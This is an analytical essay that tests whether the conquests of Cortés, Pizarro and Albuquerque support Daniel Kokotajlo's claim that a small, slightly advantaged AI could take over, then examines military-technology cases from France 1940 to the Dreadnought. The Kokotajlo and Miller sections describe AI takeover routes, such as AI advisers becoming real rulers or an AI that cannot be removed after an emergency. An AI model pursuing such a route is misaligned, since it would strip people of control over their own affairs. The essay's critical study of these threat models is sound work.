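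J. C. Sharman doubts that European military methods explain much of the expansion. His article *Myths of military revolution* argues that overseas expeditions lacked the features of the European military revolution, such as new gunpowder tactics, and that they relied on local allies and deferred to strong states. According to London Review Bookshop's page on his later book, *Empires of the Weak*, Europeans won control of the sea by default because land-based rulers cared little about it. Subrahmanyam and Parker partly agree about Asia, writing that 168 men with 67 horses could not have destroyed the Mughal Empire. But they think even a slight military edge was decisive against societies that had been isolated from Eurasian technology.

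Sharman is persuasive on Asia, although Egypt and Gujarat did send fleets against the Portuguese, who therefore had to fight for some of their control of the sea. His argument is less damaging to Guilmartin's account of Peru. Steel and horses were too old to belong to any sixteenth-century military revolution, but they gave the Spaniards a large advantage over people who had neither.

### Allies, epidemics and captured rulers

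Native allies made up nearly all of the army that took Tenochtitlan. The historian Matthew Restall, in *The three greatest myths of the Fall of Tenochtitlán* (Oxford University Press), puts the Spanish share of the attackers below 1 percent, which means that about 1,000 Spaniards fought in an army of more than 100,000. Many of the allies were subjects of the Aztec empire, and some came from its ruling cities. Native allies kept fighting alongside the Spaniards after 1521. In 1560 the rulers of Huejotzingo reminded the king that their people had fought beside the Spaniards from Michoacan to Guatemala, according to a passage from Restall's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* reproduced in Far Outliers' *New World Allies of the Conquistadors* (2012).

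The allies probably could not have taken the city in 1521 on their own. Tlaxcala had resisted the Aztecs for decades without defeating them. The Spaniards brought horsemen who could break an enemy formation, warships for the lake, and a commander from outside the region whom rival cities could follow without submitting to one another. Spanish weapons also helped with recruiting, since Tlaxcala allied with the Spaniards only after failing to destroy them in battle. But the allies' departure after the June defeat shows how much the Spaniards depended on them.

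Taking the ruler hostage worked much better in Peru than in Mexico. The Aztecs stopped obeying Moctezuma and chose a new emperor, while Atahualpa's generals waited for eight months, long enough for Pizarro to receive reinforcements. After Atahualpa's death, the Inca civil war helped Pizarro again, because the losing side saw the Spaniards as liberators. The empire also had roughly one ethnic Inca for every 90 subjects, and many of the peoples it had conquered had little reason to defend it.

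Smallpox reached central Mexico in 1520, after Cortés had already captured Moctezuma and allied with Tlaxcala. It killed Moctezuma's successor and weakened Tenochtitlan before and during the siege, but it also killed the Spaniards' allies. In Peru, an epidemic arrived before the Spanish invasion. Historians are not certain that it was smallpox, but by killing the emperor and his heir it probably set off the war that divided the empire. Disease did not help the Portuguese in this way. Philip Hoffman's *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?* points out that South Asians had the same immunity as Europeans.

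Disease may have helped Spain more in holding Mexico than in conquering it. In August 1521 the Spaniards controlled very little of the country. Tetzcoco and Tlaxcala were in a better position to dominate the region, and Restall counts another 26 years of war in and around the former Aztec Empire. Over those decades settlers kept arriving from Spain while epidemics killed most of the native population, including the allies who might have challenged Spanish rule.

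### Kokotajlo's argument

Kokotajlo was answering people who thought that an AI would need more power than the rest of the world combined before it could take over. In his view, the three conquests show that a small force can sometimes take a large region quickly, even with a tiny share of the world's resources and only slightly better technology and cunning than its opponents. It can do so even if it also knows little about the region and its members are fighting among themselves, as the conquistadors were.

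He concludes that somewhat better software for drones, cyberattacks, intelligence and persuasion might be enough for an AI to take over, and that it would not need godlike machines. He also suggests that the war might be between two groups of humans, one of them advised by AI. That group could win and find that its advisers had become the real rulers, much as Tlaxcala helped Spain defeat the Aztecs and ended up under Spanish rule.

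Kokotajlo argues that equipment alone was not enough. He imagines Cortés giving all his gear to 500 local warriors, training them to use it expertly and leaving. He doubts they would have conquered Mexico, even with their better local knowledge. He attributes the difference to the Spaniards' strategic and diplomatic skill, which he traces to experience. Spain had already conquered the Canary Islands, and Pizarro could learn from Cortés.

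The answer depends on who the 500 are. If they were Tlaxcaltecs, they would have had tens of thousands of countrymen behind them and might well have beaten the Aztecs. If they came from a small town, they would probably have failed, though not necessarily for lack of cunning. Unlike Cortés, they would have had no ships bringing more men, no distant king to invoke and no immunity to smallpox, and their neighbours would have had old grudges against them. The thought experiment makes a fair case that the weapons were not enough on their own, but it does not show that skill was what the 500 lacked. Kokotajlo later told a reader that he could be persuaded the 500 would have done as well as Cortés.

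The most serious objection was that epidemics had wrecked the American states and that technology and strategy were secondary. Matthew Barnett, one of the readers Kokotajlo credits with this objection, argued that Europeans did not conquer most of Africa until the late nineteenth century because Africans were immune to Old World diseases. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because many African states also had iron weapons and horses, and malaria killed Europeans in large numbers.

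Kokotajlo replied that even if disease had removed 90 percent of a state's strength, the conquistadors would still have beaten opponents 1,000 times their size, rather than 10,000 times. Barnett thought a society that lost nine-tenths of its people would also lose its chain of command, and therefore far more than nine-tenths of its power. Kokotajlo came to believe that the death toll at the time of the conquests was nearer half. He expected to find that the Black Death, which was about as deadly, had not let small bands of outsiders take over European kingdoms. He was right, but Europe faced no expedition with unfamiliar weapons that could have exploited the plague.

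Both men were using a misleading ratio. Cortés had a coalition army of perhaps 100,000 at the decisive siege, so he did not beat a state thousands of times the size of his force. His impressive feat was to lead that coalition and end up ruling it.

Kokotajlo at first qualified his conclusion with "In times of chaos & disruption, at least", though he thought such times were common. He later withdrew this caveat after reading "three giant history books", which he does not name in the post. The order of events in Mexico supports withdrawing it, because Cortés made his main alliance before smallpox arrived. But Pizarro arrived in Peru at the end of a civil war that an epidemic had probably caused, which supports the caveat, and nobody knows how he would have fared against a united empire. Albuquerque succeeded without an epidemic, but he took ports and left the large states in place.

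### The expeditions that failed

Kokotajlo denies that he picked only the successes. He argues that three great conquests by people from one small region within a few decades can hardly be a coincidence, and that the conquistadors did not have many failures to set against them. He had never heard of Albuquerque when he guessed from Cortés and Pizarro that a third such story must exist, and then he found it. But someone who looks for another success will tend to find one, and Kokotajlo did not search for failures in the same way.

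Many small expeditions failed. Narváez, whom Cortés had captured in 1520, led his own expedition to Florida in 1528 with much the same equipment. About 400 men landed, and four were left eight years later, according to Christians Read's *Panfilo de Narvaez* (2019). Pedro de Alvarado, one of Cortés's chief officers, tried to seize the northern Inca lands in 1534. Dyck describes how his crossing of the snowbound Andes ended in disaster, and he then found that another Spaniard had got there first.

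| Expedition | Dates | European force | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albuquerque at Melaka | 1511 | 1,500 men | City taken |
| Albuquerque at Aden | 1513 | About 20 ships | Assault failed |
| Cortés in Mexico | 1519–1521 | 500 men, later 1,000 | Aztec capital taken |
| Narváez in Florida | 1528–1536 | About 400 men | Four survivors reached Mexico |
| Pizarro in Peru | 1532–1533 | 168 men, later more | Inca capital taken |
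| Alvarado in Ecuador | 1534–1535 | About 500 men | Many died; he sold his army to a rival |
| De Soto in the American South | 1539–1543 | Over 600 men | About half survived; no conquest |

More resources did not guarantee a better result. Portugal and the Habsburgs committed huge numbers of men and sums of money to North Africa, which a review of *Empires of the Weak* in the Asian Review of Books calls a "black hole" for both.

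Kokotajlo could fairly answer that Florida had no empire to capture and that the Spaniards succeeded against the two largest states in the Americas. But that answer supports a narrower lesson, that a small force did best where it could seize a capital or a ruler and recruit the empire's discontented subjects. The three successes were also not independent, since Pizarro knew what Cortés had done. They disprove the claim that a small group can never take over a much larger society, but they don't show how often it happens.

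The selection problem is worse in a longer catalogue that the economist James Miller published in January 2026. To show that fears about superintelligence extend patterns people have already seen, Miller describes thirteen ways it could go wrong and pairs each with historical precedents. Under takeover, he lists Cortés, Pizarro, the Portuguese, the Norman conquest of England, the Bolshevik seizure of power in 1917, the Manchu conquest of China, the East India Company, Napoleon, and Sam Altman's return to OpenAI five days after its board dismissed him in 2023.

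The list shows many routes to power. The Manchus entered Beijing in 1644 after a Chinese general allied with them against rebels, and Miller compares them to an AI system that people bring in during an emergency and cannot remove afterwards. But Miller chose each case because the pattern had caused harm. He includes the Bolsheviks and leaves out the communists who failed to take Berlin in January 1919. He also claims that a superintelligence would have a much larger advantage than Cortés had, which is an assumption about AI that none of these cases can test.

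### Striking cases and base rates

Forecasters often start from a base rate, the frequency of an outcome in a class of similar events, and then adjust it for the case at hand. *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Zach Freitas-Groff, 2023) applies this method to artificial general intelligence (AGI) more capable than humans. It uses six classes of events: known threats of human extinction, the rise of more intelligent species, the power of governments and companies, earlier inventions, harm from existing AI systems, and defects in consumer products. The six classes do not include military conquest.

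His estimate of the chance that AGI causes human extinction by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how he combined the classes. The share of humanity's present resources that AGI would control ranged from 5 to 60 percent, with averages of about 16 to 26 percent. He calls the exercise rough and warns against treating the figures as final.

Critics call this sort of argument "reference-class tennis", because each side can keep choosing the reference class that suits it. Freitas-Groff answers that some classes are more plausible than others, and that the exercise at least shows which comparison a high or low estimate depends on. His own estimates rise as he gives more weight to what humans have done to other animals. This is useful to know, but a range of 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6 leaves most of the disagreement unresolved.

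One of his methods, which he uses for inventions, shows how much the missing failures could weaken the argument from conquest. It starts by assuming half a success and half a failure, then adds the real cases, so an outcome that happened k times in n cases has an estimated chance of (k + 0.5) ÷ (n + 1). If the only expeditions on record were the three that Kokotajlo describes, and all three counted as successes, the next one would have an 88 percent chance of success (3.5 ÷ 4). If a complete list had 30 expeditions and the same three successes, the chance would be about 11 percent (3.5 ÷ 31). The 30 is hypothetical, because no one has compiled such a list. Anyone who compiles one will have to decide whether taking a port counts as conquering a state, and whether to credit the fall of Tenochtitlan to the Spaniards or to the Tlaxcaltecs.

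## Why the same weapons gave different results

Narváez failed in Florida with much the same equipment as Cortés had in Mexico, but the two expeditions met very different opponents. France in 1940 is a better test, because both sides had modern tanks and aircraft, and Germany won with fewer tanks. How much an army gains from a weapon depends heavily on how it organises and trains people to use it. Organisation and training are part of adoption capacity, the money and organisational change a state needs before it can use a new weapon well.

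### France, 1940

Germany attacked on 10 May 1940 with ten panzer (armoured) divisions, which had 2,582 tanks between them.

| German tank | Number | Main weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Panzer I | 554 | Machine guns |
| Panzer II | 920 | 20 mm gun |
| Panzer III | 349 | 37 mm gun |
| Panzer IV | 280 | Short 75 mm gun |
| Czech-built types | 325 | 37 mm gun |
| Command tanks | 154 | Machine guns |

The French army had about 3,250 tanks on its north-eastern front, and the British had several hundred more. The Germans had 2,582. If all the French and German tanks had met in one battle, each German tank would have had to be about 1.6 times as effective as a French one to break even under Lanchester's square law ((3,250 ÷ 2,582)²). Many German tanks were clearly worse than the French ones, since more than half were Panzer Is and IIs, which could do little damage to a well-armoured opponent. The French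 SOMUA S35 had a 47 mm gun and thicker armour than any German tank.

The S35 also had serious faults. Trench Art's *The French S35 Was a Good Tank Wasted by Bad Generals* reports that four out of five had no radio, so their commanders could not easily report what they saw or receive new orders during a battle. Most German tanks had at least a radio receiver. The S35's commander also had to operate the gun. The Germans had a smaller advantage here, because only the Panzer III and IV, about a quarter of their tanks, had room in the turret for a separate gunner and loader.

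Germany kept its tanks together in the panzer divisions, with motorised infantry, artillery and engineers who could keep up with them. France had some good mechanised cavalry divisions but spread many of its other tanks along the front in small units to support the infantry. It formed its 1st Armoured Division only in January 1940. That division still lacked half its motorcycles when the Germans attacked, and it lost all its tanks on 15 and 16 May. Four of the German panzer divisions were new too. According to Weapons and Warfare, the army converted them from light divisions over the winter and had so few tanks to spare that each got only one tank regiment, while the older divisions had two. But the Germans had already learned from their campaign in Poland.

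French troops could stop panzer divisions in the kind of battle they had prepared for. At Gembloux in Belgium, on 14 and 15 May, they held off a German corps that had about 600 tanks. They had to withdraw because other German divisions had broken through at Sedan, about 100 kilometres to the south. On 17 May, Colonel Charles de Gaulle's armoured division drove the Germans out of Montcornet, on the route of their advance, but it had too little support to hold the town under air attack.

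In *Germany's new form of war*, the historian Adam Tooze tells Laurence Rees that the popular belief that Germany won with a wholly new kind of mechanised warfare is a complete myth. The British force in France was fully motorised, while much of the German army walked. Infantry and artillery did most of the early fighting when the Germans crossed the river Meuse at Sedan on 13 May. Germany had only a narrow superiority in the air, which it got by risking its whole air force on the opening attack. It had not armed for a war of movement either. The army's 1936 plan gave more money to fortifications than to mobile armoured units, and in December 1939 Hitler ordered ammunition production tripled for what he expected to be a slow advance to the Channel.

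Tooze is right that the Germans did not plan a revolution, but he plays down the machines too much. Infantry could win the crossing at Sedan, but soldiers on foot could not have covered the more than 200 kilometres to the Channel in a week. The panzer divisions did, and cut off the Allied armies in Belgium.

The advance was that fast in large part because General Heinz Guderian decided to turn west on 14 May, the day after crossing the Meuse, and pulled the rest of the army after him. Weapons and Warfare calls this the decisive moment and says that the German High Command temporarily lost control of the battle. The French commanders reacted much more slowly. Their commander-in-chief, Maurice Gamelin, had no radio at his headquarters, and by the time orders reached the front, the Germans had often moved on.

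The Germans were also lucky. They originally planned to advance through Belgium, much as the Allies expected. In January 1940 an aircraft carrying part of the plan came down in Belgium, and Hitler later adopted a bolder plan that the High Command had rejected as too risky. The Germans sent most of their armour through the Ardennes forest on a few narrow roads, where Allied bombers could have caught it. The Allies sent their best mobile troops north, away from the breakthrough. If they had spotted the columns in time, or if Guderian had waited for the infantry, the campaign might have been long, even with the same tanks. The Germans won, but they still lost 839 tanks, about a third of those they started with.

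A year later Germany planned the same sort of campaign against the Soviet Union. The historian Karl-Heinz Frieser calls the French campaign an improvised Blitzkrieg that succeeded and the Russian one a planned Blitzkrieg that failed.

### The stirrup

Many armies had stirrups, but few fought like medieval knights. In *Medieval Technology and Social Change* (1962), the historian Lynn White argued that the stirrup produced both the knight and feudalism, the system in which lords granted land in return for military service.

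White argued that stirrups braced a rider, who could then hold a lance firmly under his arm and strike with the weight of the moving horse. Historians call this mounted shock combat. In his account, Charles Martel, the ruler of the Franks in what is now France and Germany, saw what the stirrup made possible in the 730s and began to replace infantry with cavalry. Warhorses were expensive, so Martel granted land, much of it taken from the church, to men who would fight on horseback. White argued that those grants grew into feudalism. His evidence included the Frankish shift from throwing axes to lances and longer swords.

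Peter Sawyer and Rodney Hilton attacked this reasoning in a 1963 review, *Technical Determinism*. In the part about the stirrup, Sawyer objected that the device made new methods possible but not inevitable, so it could not by itself explain why anyone adopted them. White had conceded much of this in the book, writing that a new device "merely opens a door, it does not compel one to enter", but in other passages he wrote as if the changes had to follow.

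The dates were a further problem. Hemming's *The Great Stirrup Controversy* credits two 1970 articles, by Donald Bullough and Bernard Bachrach, with demolishing most of White's evidence. Arab accounts of Martel's victory near Tours in 732 describe the Franks fighting on foot. According to Hemming's *The Pictorial Evidence*, the earliest securely dated manuscript pictures of stirrups in the region come from the early ninth century. The lack of earlier pictures is weak evidence, because few manuscripts survive, but later battles provide stronger evidence. The Anglo-Saxons knew about stirrups and still fought on foot at Hastings in 1066. The Bayeux Tapestry, made soon afterwards, shows many of their Norman opponents throwing spears or stabbing overhand. Mounted shock combat became common only in the twelfth century, about four hundred years after White's date.

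Experiments have also weakened the mechanical part of the argument. Peter Connolly reconstructed a Roman saddle with four horns that gripped the rider, and Ann Hyland, a historian and expert rider, tested one on her own horse. They showed that a rider without stirrups could sit securely enough to thrust with a heavy lance. In 2016 Alan Williams, David Edge and Tobias Capwell measured lance blows and found that stirrups added less than 30 percent to their power. Later saddles and lance rests made a larger difference, doubling the energy of the blow, but nobody credits them with creating a new social order.

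Historians have largely abandoned White's claim that the stirrup caused feudalism, though Hemming found a 2021 textbook that still repeats much of it. They have not settled how feudal institutions began, and many doubt that "feudalism" is a useful term. Stephen Morillo argues that cavalry tends to dominate where governments are weak, with or without a new invention. Training good infantry takes a strong central government, whereas landowning families can bring up their own sons to fight on horseback. His explanation also fits medieval Japan. The Byzantine army probably adopted stirrups around 600 because it had already come to rely more on cavalry, which would reverse White's sequence.

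### The Gulf War, 1991

Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990. According to Jamieson's *The Victor* (2015), the United States and thirty-eight other nations went to war to free it. They began bombing Iraqi forces on 17 January 1991 and launched a ground campaign on 24 February that lasted about 100 hours. American Heritage reports that 147 Americans were killed in action and 467 were wounded.

Most commentators credited technology. They believed that stealth aircraft and precision-guided weapons had broken the Iraqi army before the ground attack began, and that American M1A1 tanks then defeated what was left of it from a safe distance. The tanks' thermal sights detected heat, so crews could see through darkness and dust. Others thought the Iraqis lost because they were outnumbered, badly trained and unwilling to fight.

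Biddle (1996) argued in *Victory Misunderstood* that neither side of the debate had explained how 795,000 troops could defeat such a large Iraqi army and lose only about 240 dead. That is less than one death per 3,000 soldiers, under a tenth of Israel's rate in the Six-Day War of 1967. About 2,000 Iraqi tanks survived the bombing, and at least 600 of them belonged to units that fought back. At Medina Ridge, an American brigade attacked and destroyed a similarly sized Iraqi brigade in prepared positions without losing a soldier.

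The M1A1 cannot be the whole explanation, because the US Marines lost an even smaller share of their tanks than the Army did, and they mostly had 1960s designs without thermal sights. At the Army's training centre in the Mojave Desert, M1A1 units usually lost mock battles to an opposing force that simulated the T-72, Iraq's best tank. That force had the advantage of constant training on familiar ground, but its record still shows that the M1A1 did not guarantee an easy win. Poor Iraqi skill does not fully explain the result either. The Arab armies of 1967 were arguably no better, yet they destroyed about 300 Israeli tanks, while the Coalition lost about 15 in 1991.

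Biddle's own explanation is that new weapons made old mistakes far more damaging. The Republican Guard, Iraq's best troops, put their tanks behind heaps of loose sand instead of digging them into the ground. On a flat desert the Americans could aim at the heaps, and shells went through the sand, through the tank and out the other side. The Guard's forward observers also failed to warn the main force of the American approach. Weeks of bombing made this mistake worse, because Iraqi crews had learned to leave their tanks and take shelter when they heard explosions. Many were still in the shelters when the ground attack reached them. Air power thus helped even the Marines' older tanks, which often fired at empty vehicles.

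#### The simulations of 73 Easting

Biddle tested the idea on the battle of 73 Easting. On 26 February, in a sandstorm, three troops (company-sized units) of the US 2nd Armored Cavalry Regiment attacked a Republican Guard brigade. One troop, with 9 tanks and 12 lighter Bradley vehicles, hit 69 Iraqi armoured vehicles in about 40 minutes. In all, the Iraqis lost 113 armoured vehicles, while their fire destroyed one Bradley and killed one American.

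Researchers from the Army and other defence institutions reconstructed what every vehicle had done, minute by minute. They could then refight the battle in a computer model called Janus, correcting Iraqi mistakes or removing American advantages while keeping everything else as close as possible to the original. When they changed nothing, the Americans lost an average of two vehicles in the model, close to the real figure.

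| Case | Change from the real battle | American vehicles lost |
|---|---|---|
| Base | None | 2 |
| A | Iraqis dig in properly and receive a warning | Almost 50 |
| B | Iraqis dig in properly but receive no warning | 5 |
| C | Iraqis receive a warning but do not dig in | About 2 |
| D | As C, and Americans have no thermal sights | 39 |
| E | Americans have no thermal sights | 16 |
| F | Americans have no thermal sights or control of the air | 40 |
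| G | Americans advance in a long, straggling formation | More than 25 |

In case A the Americans lost more than 70 percent of their vehicles, and Iraqi losses fell from 86 to about 30. A properly dug-in tank stays entirely below ground until its commander, looking out of the hatch, sees a target. With thermal sights, the Americans could see much further through the sandstorm than the Iraqis could, but there was nothing above ground to see. So the fight began at short range, against Iraqi crews who were ready.

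In the simulation, the Americans lost about 50 vehicles when the Iraqis corrected both mistakes, compared with two when they made both. Correcting one mistake alone added three losses, and correcting the other alone added almost none, so adding the two effects would predict a total of only about five. Multiplying them also gives about five (2 × 2.5 × 1), so skill and technology did not literally multiply each other. Either mistake was enough to let the Americans win with few losses, so the Iraqis gained little until they corrected both. The value of the thermal sights also depended on Iraqi behaviour. Without them, the Americans lost 14 more vehicles when the Iraqis made both mistakes, but 37 more when the Iraqis had been warned.

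These runs have limits. Janus gives every crew American levels of skill unless someone programs in a mistake, so case A represents first-rate soldiers in Iraqi tanks, not the real Iraqi army in better-dug positions. The simulated Americans also kept to their original movements, but real commanders might have stopped and called for air strikes once they began losing vehicles. The Army's own runs gave the Iraqis only partly improved positions, and American losses stayed close to those in cases B and C. All the runs simulate one battle in a sandstorm, and a model tested against only that battle may be wrong about others.

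The political scientist Daryl Press thought that either superior technology or superior skill would have been enough in the Gulf War. As evidence for skill, he cited the fighting near the Burqan oil field, where Marines with older equipment beat off an Iraqi counterattack without loss. Biddle (1997), in *Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"*, replied that skilled defenders had often done this, whereas most of the war's ground battles were attacks on prepared positions. As evidence for technology, Press cited a battle at Wadi al-Batin, where he thought Iraqi shells could not penetrate the M1A1 even at close range. Biddle calculated that at least 76 Iraqi tanks there scored no more than 11 hits, yet the Iraqis still destroyed four M1A1s by hitting the thinner armour on their sides or rear.

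Biddle has the better argument about these battles, but he and Press were partly answering different questions. Press asked why the war was one-sided, and Biddle asked why the Coalition's losses were so low. The Coalition might well have won comfortably with only one of its advantages but lost many more people.

Biddle concluded that a technical lead matters much more when a skilled army fights an unskilled one than when the two are equally skilled. His results also imply that partial improvement may not save a weaker army. Few armies defend as well as the nearly faultless one in case A, so a country with a large lead in weapons may often face opponents who make at least one fatal mistake.

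### Superior weapons without lasting control

The Coalition stopped after freeing Kuwait, and Saddam Hussein remained in power. The war, which writers on AI now use as an analogy, still raised American expectations of what technology could achieve. Malkasian's *Long-term Implications of Gulf War on US Strategy and Concepts* describes how the campaigns in Bosnia and Kosovo later in the 1990s strengthened the belief that the United States could reach its goals largely through air power. Local ground forces had also fought in both places, but this did little to change that belief. Other wars went wrong at different stages between winning battles and securing lasting control.

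Italy invaded Ethiopia again in October 1935, almost forty years after its defeat at Adwa, this time with aircraft, tanks and poison gas. It took the capital the following May. Ethiopian guerrillas kept fighting, and in 1941 they and British-led forces drove the Italians out. Italy had conquered Ethiopia but could not hold it, because by then it was also at war with Britain, over which it had no such advantage in weapons.

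In Vietnam, the United States won most of the large battles but failed to turn those victories into conquest. It did not invade the North, partly for fear of war with China, so North Vietnam could keep sending troops south. North Vietnam also received modern weapons from the Soviet Union and China, which made the American technical lead smaller than a comparison of the two countries' own industries would suggest.

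The Soviet Union and the United States both failed to turn initial conquest in Afghanistan into lasting control. Soviet forces seized Kabul, the capital, within days in December 1979 but left in 1989 without having secured the countryside. The resistance had bases in Pakistan and, from 1986, American anti-aircraft missiles. In 2001 American aircraft and Afghan militias overthrew the Taliban, the Islamist movement then ruling Afghanistan, in about two months. Taliban leaders also rebuilt their forces in Pakistan. Precision weapons could kill insurgents once someone had found them, but they could not give the new government honest officials or public support.

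By 2021 the Afghan government had about 300,000 soldiers and police on paper. Their American weapons were better than the Taliban's, and they had an air force, which the Taliban lacked. But many of the men existed only on the payroll, and the foreign contractors who repaired the aircraft left with the American troops. In August the Taliban captured most of the provincial capitals in less than two weeks, often without a fight, and entered Kabul.

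## How fast rivals copy or counter a new weapon

How long a technological lead lasts depends mainly on how visible the weapon is, what it costs, what skills it needs, whether anyone will sell it, and how badly rivals need it to survive. An army can usually buy a weapon much faster than it can learn to use and maintain it, which lengthens the first owner's lead. The Afghan government, for example, had modern aircraft in 2021 but could not keep them flying after its foreign mechanics left.

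### What sets the life of an edge

Few weapons stay secret for long once an army uses them. Engineers can take apart an enemy drone that crashes behind their lines, and soldiers who survive a cavalry charge have seen what cavalry can do. Greek fire, an incendiary liquid that Byzantine ships sprayed at enemy vessels, was an exception. The Byzantine Empire guarded the recipe so well that chemists still do not know exactly what the liquid contained.

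Michael Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory, from *The Diffusion of Military Power*, predicts that fewer rivals will adopt a weapon if it is expensive or forces them to change how they recruit, train and fight.

| | Little organisational change | Much organisational change |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap | Spreads to almost everyone | Spreads to flexible groups, even poor ones |
| Expensive | Spreads to rich states | Spreads to very few, so the lead lasts longest |

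Few navies have copied the American carrier fleet because aircraft carriers are expensive and hard to operate. Suicide bombing is cheap, but an established armed group may have to change its whole way of working to adopt it. Horowitz used the age of terrorist groups to measure their flexibility, assuming that older groups are more set in their ways. Critics writing for H-Diplo/ISSF argued that size would be a better measure. The dispute points to a practical weakness in Horowitz's theory, because a forecaster who cannot measure a rival's flexibility beforehand cannot say how soon it will copy a weapon.

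A state that lacks the skill to build a weapon can sometimes buy one. The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019) notes that even great powers sell advanced weapons, and that governments have export controls because technical difficulty alone is not enough to prevent copying. A state in danger can also devote almost any amount of resources to matching a rival's weapon, as the Soviet Union did to test an atomic bomb just over four years after the first American test.

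Innovations often spread along an S-shaped curve, according to a *Book Review* of Horowitz in the Yale Review of International Studies. A simple model shows why. Let p be the share of rivals that have the weapon, and suppose that it grows in proportion both to those who have it, since others learn from them, and to those who still lack it:

dp/dt = rp(1 − p)

The constant r sets how fast the share grows. If r is 0.5 per year, the share takes 4.8 years to rise from 1 to 10 percent but only another 8.8 years to go from 10 to 90 percent. Doubling r halves both times. The first owner has its best chance during the slow start, when almost nobody else has the weapon.

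### Ten thousand years of borrowing

*Rise of the war machines* (Turchin, Hoyer and colleagues, 2021) examines what drove military technology before the Industrial Revolution, using data from 35 regions around the world over almost 10,000 years. For each century, it records which of 46 technologies the society in each region used, including types of metal, armour, projectile and fortification. The data cover 373 societies, from independent villages to empires.

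One theory they tested holds that technology grows in proportion to the world's population and to the technology that people already have:

dT/dt = kNT

Here T is the level of technology, N is world population and k is a constant. A larger population contains more potential inventors, and each existing technique gives them more to build on. Doubling both N and T would make technology grow four times as fast.

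The researchers then checked which conditions in one century predicted a region's level of military technology in the next. World population did, as did closeness to the Silk Roads, the trade routes across Eurasia, which they used to measure how well connected a region was. The spread of iron and cavalry also predicted further advances. Turchin and colleagues think mounted raiders from the steppe forced farming societies to adopt cavalry and develop better armour, crossbows and walls. These three factors, together with farm yields, accounted for 72 percent of the variation, although the effect of farm yields did not hold up in every check.

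A state's size and the sophistication of its government had no detectable effect. Arabia, for example, had no large state in the early first millennium, but it adopted much of the Eurasian military package around the year 300, as trade drew it closer to Rome and Persia.

Size may still matter in an arms race. The data record only whether a society used a weapon on a significant scale, not how many it had, so Britain and Germany would have scored the same for modern battleships in 1910. The study also does not separate invention, borrowing and conquest by a better-armed neighbour, and its statistics cannot prove causation. Its time steps are a century long, so it could miss a lead that lasted 50 years.

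### The Musket Wars

In New Zealand, Māori tribes copied and countered the musket within about a generation. They had no firearms before European ships began to visit. In 1807 or 1808, at Moremonui on the northern coast, warriors of the Ngāti Whātua tribe ambushed a force from Ngāpuhi, their northern neighbours, who had some muskets. According to NZHistory's *Hongi Hika*, the attackers had only traditional hand weapons but took advantage of the time Ngāpuhi needed to reload. If reloading takes 30 seconds, a man running at 5 metres a second can cover 150 metres before the next shot. The Ngāpuhi chief Hongi Hika survived, but his uncle and two of his brothers died.

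Hongi came to believe that muskets would work if he had enough of them. Ten men who each need 30 seconds to reload can together fire one shot every three seconds, which determined attackers might survive, while three hundred men can fire ten shots a second.

In 1820 Hongi sailed to England, where he met King George IV. He traded many of his presents for guns in Sydney on the way back and reached home in July 1821 with several hundred muskets. That September he led about 2,000 men, perhaps half of them with muskets, against the Ngāti Pāoa people near present-day Auckland. The next year he attacked the Waikato tribes at Mātakitaki. The defenders had hardly any guns, and many died in the crush trying to escape across their own ditches. In 1823 his men dragged their canoes overland between lakes to attack Mokoia, an island where the Arawa people had expected to be safe. Ngāpuhi defeated Ngāti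 Whātua in 1825, about seventeen years after Moremonui.

After these raids, other tribes needed muskets to survive. European traders sold to any tribe that could pay, and Māori paid in pigs, potatoes and flax fibre, which Europeans used for rope. Some communities moved to damp ground near the flax swamps and neglected their own crops to produce more fibre. Historians disagree about whether muskets or potatoes did more to make the wars so large. Potatoes gave more food for less work than the traditional sweet potato, so more men could leave home for longer, and captives from one raid could grow the food for the next.

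Māori also redesigned their forts, or pā. Older pā often stood on steep hills behind high wooden fences, which worked well against men with clubs and spears. But musketeers could shoot through gaps in the fences or down from higher ground nearby. Builders therefore dug trenches behind the fences, where defenders could shoot from below ground level, and added projecting corners for firing along the outside of the walls. The new forts worked on the same principles as the Italian bastion.

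By the early 1830s a raid was much more likely to fail. In 1832 a Waikato army besieged a few hundred people of Te Āti Awa at Ngāmotu on the west coast. The defenders had muskets and a few cannon, which some European traders helped them fire, and the besiegers gave up after about three weeks. Ngāpuhi expeditions to Tauranga in 1832 and 1833 faced opponents who also had guns, and achieved little. NZHistory's *The Musket Wars* reports that campaigns were no longer worth fighting by then, and that tribes turned to economic rivalry.

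Keane estimates in *Musket wars* that up to 20,000 people died in the wars or as a result of them. The total population was perhaps 100,000, so the wars may have killed as many as one person in five. Ngāpuhi had a large advantage for less than ten years, from Hongi's return in 1821 to about 1830, but the population losses and new tribal boundaries remained after the balance of weapons returned.

People whom the musket trade had not reached had no chance to catch up. In 1835 about 900 people from two tribes on New Zealand's west coast sailed to the Chatham Islands, some 800 kilometres east of the mainland. They had earlier fled from better-armed neighbours. The Moriori living on the islands had no muskets and had a long-standing law against killing. The invaders killed about 300 of roughly 1,700 Moriori and enslaved most of the rest.

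### Dreadnought

Villages could buy muskets, but only a rich state could pay for a modern battle fleet. An Italian engineer, Vittorio Cuniberti, had publicised the idea behind HMS *Dreadnought* in 1903, and the American, Italian and Japanese navies were already planning similar ships. British leaders wanted to get ahead of them (Abbatiello, 2016, *Dreadnought, HMS*). The builders saved time by using guns and turrets meant for other ships, and *Dreadnought* entered service in December 1906, little more than a year after work began.

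A typical older battleship had four 12-inch guns and a mixture of smaller ones. *Dreadnought* had ten 12-inch guns and could fire eight of them to one side, as many as two older ships. Because all the heavy guns were the same size, their fire was easier to control at long range. Turbine engines let the ship sustain almost 21 knots, whereas older ships with piston engines risked breaking down if they kept up their full speed for long. The ship cost only £181,000 more than its predecessor.

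Alfred von Tirpitz, the admiral in charge of building the German fleet, nearly resigned over Britain's HMS Dreadnought, according to Skold's *The Race with No Finish Line* (2023). He had to suspend his building programme, work out how to build a similar ship and ask parliament for more money. The new German ships cost about twice as much as the old ones. German yards normally took 42 months to build one, or 35 when rushed. The ships were also too big for the Kiel Canal, which linked Germany's two coasts, and widening it took until June 1914.

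Germany's first dreadnought, *Nassau*, entered service in October 1909, according to Weapons and Warfare. That was almost three years after *Dreadnought*, and *Nassau* still had piston engines instead of turbines. Germany did not have a full squadron of four such ships until 1910.

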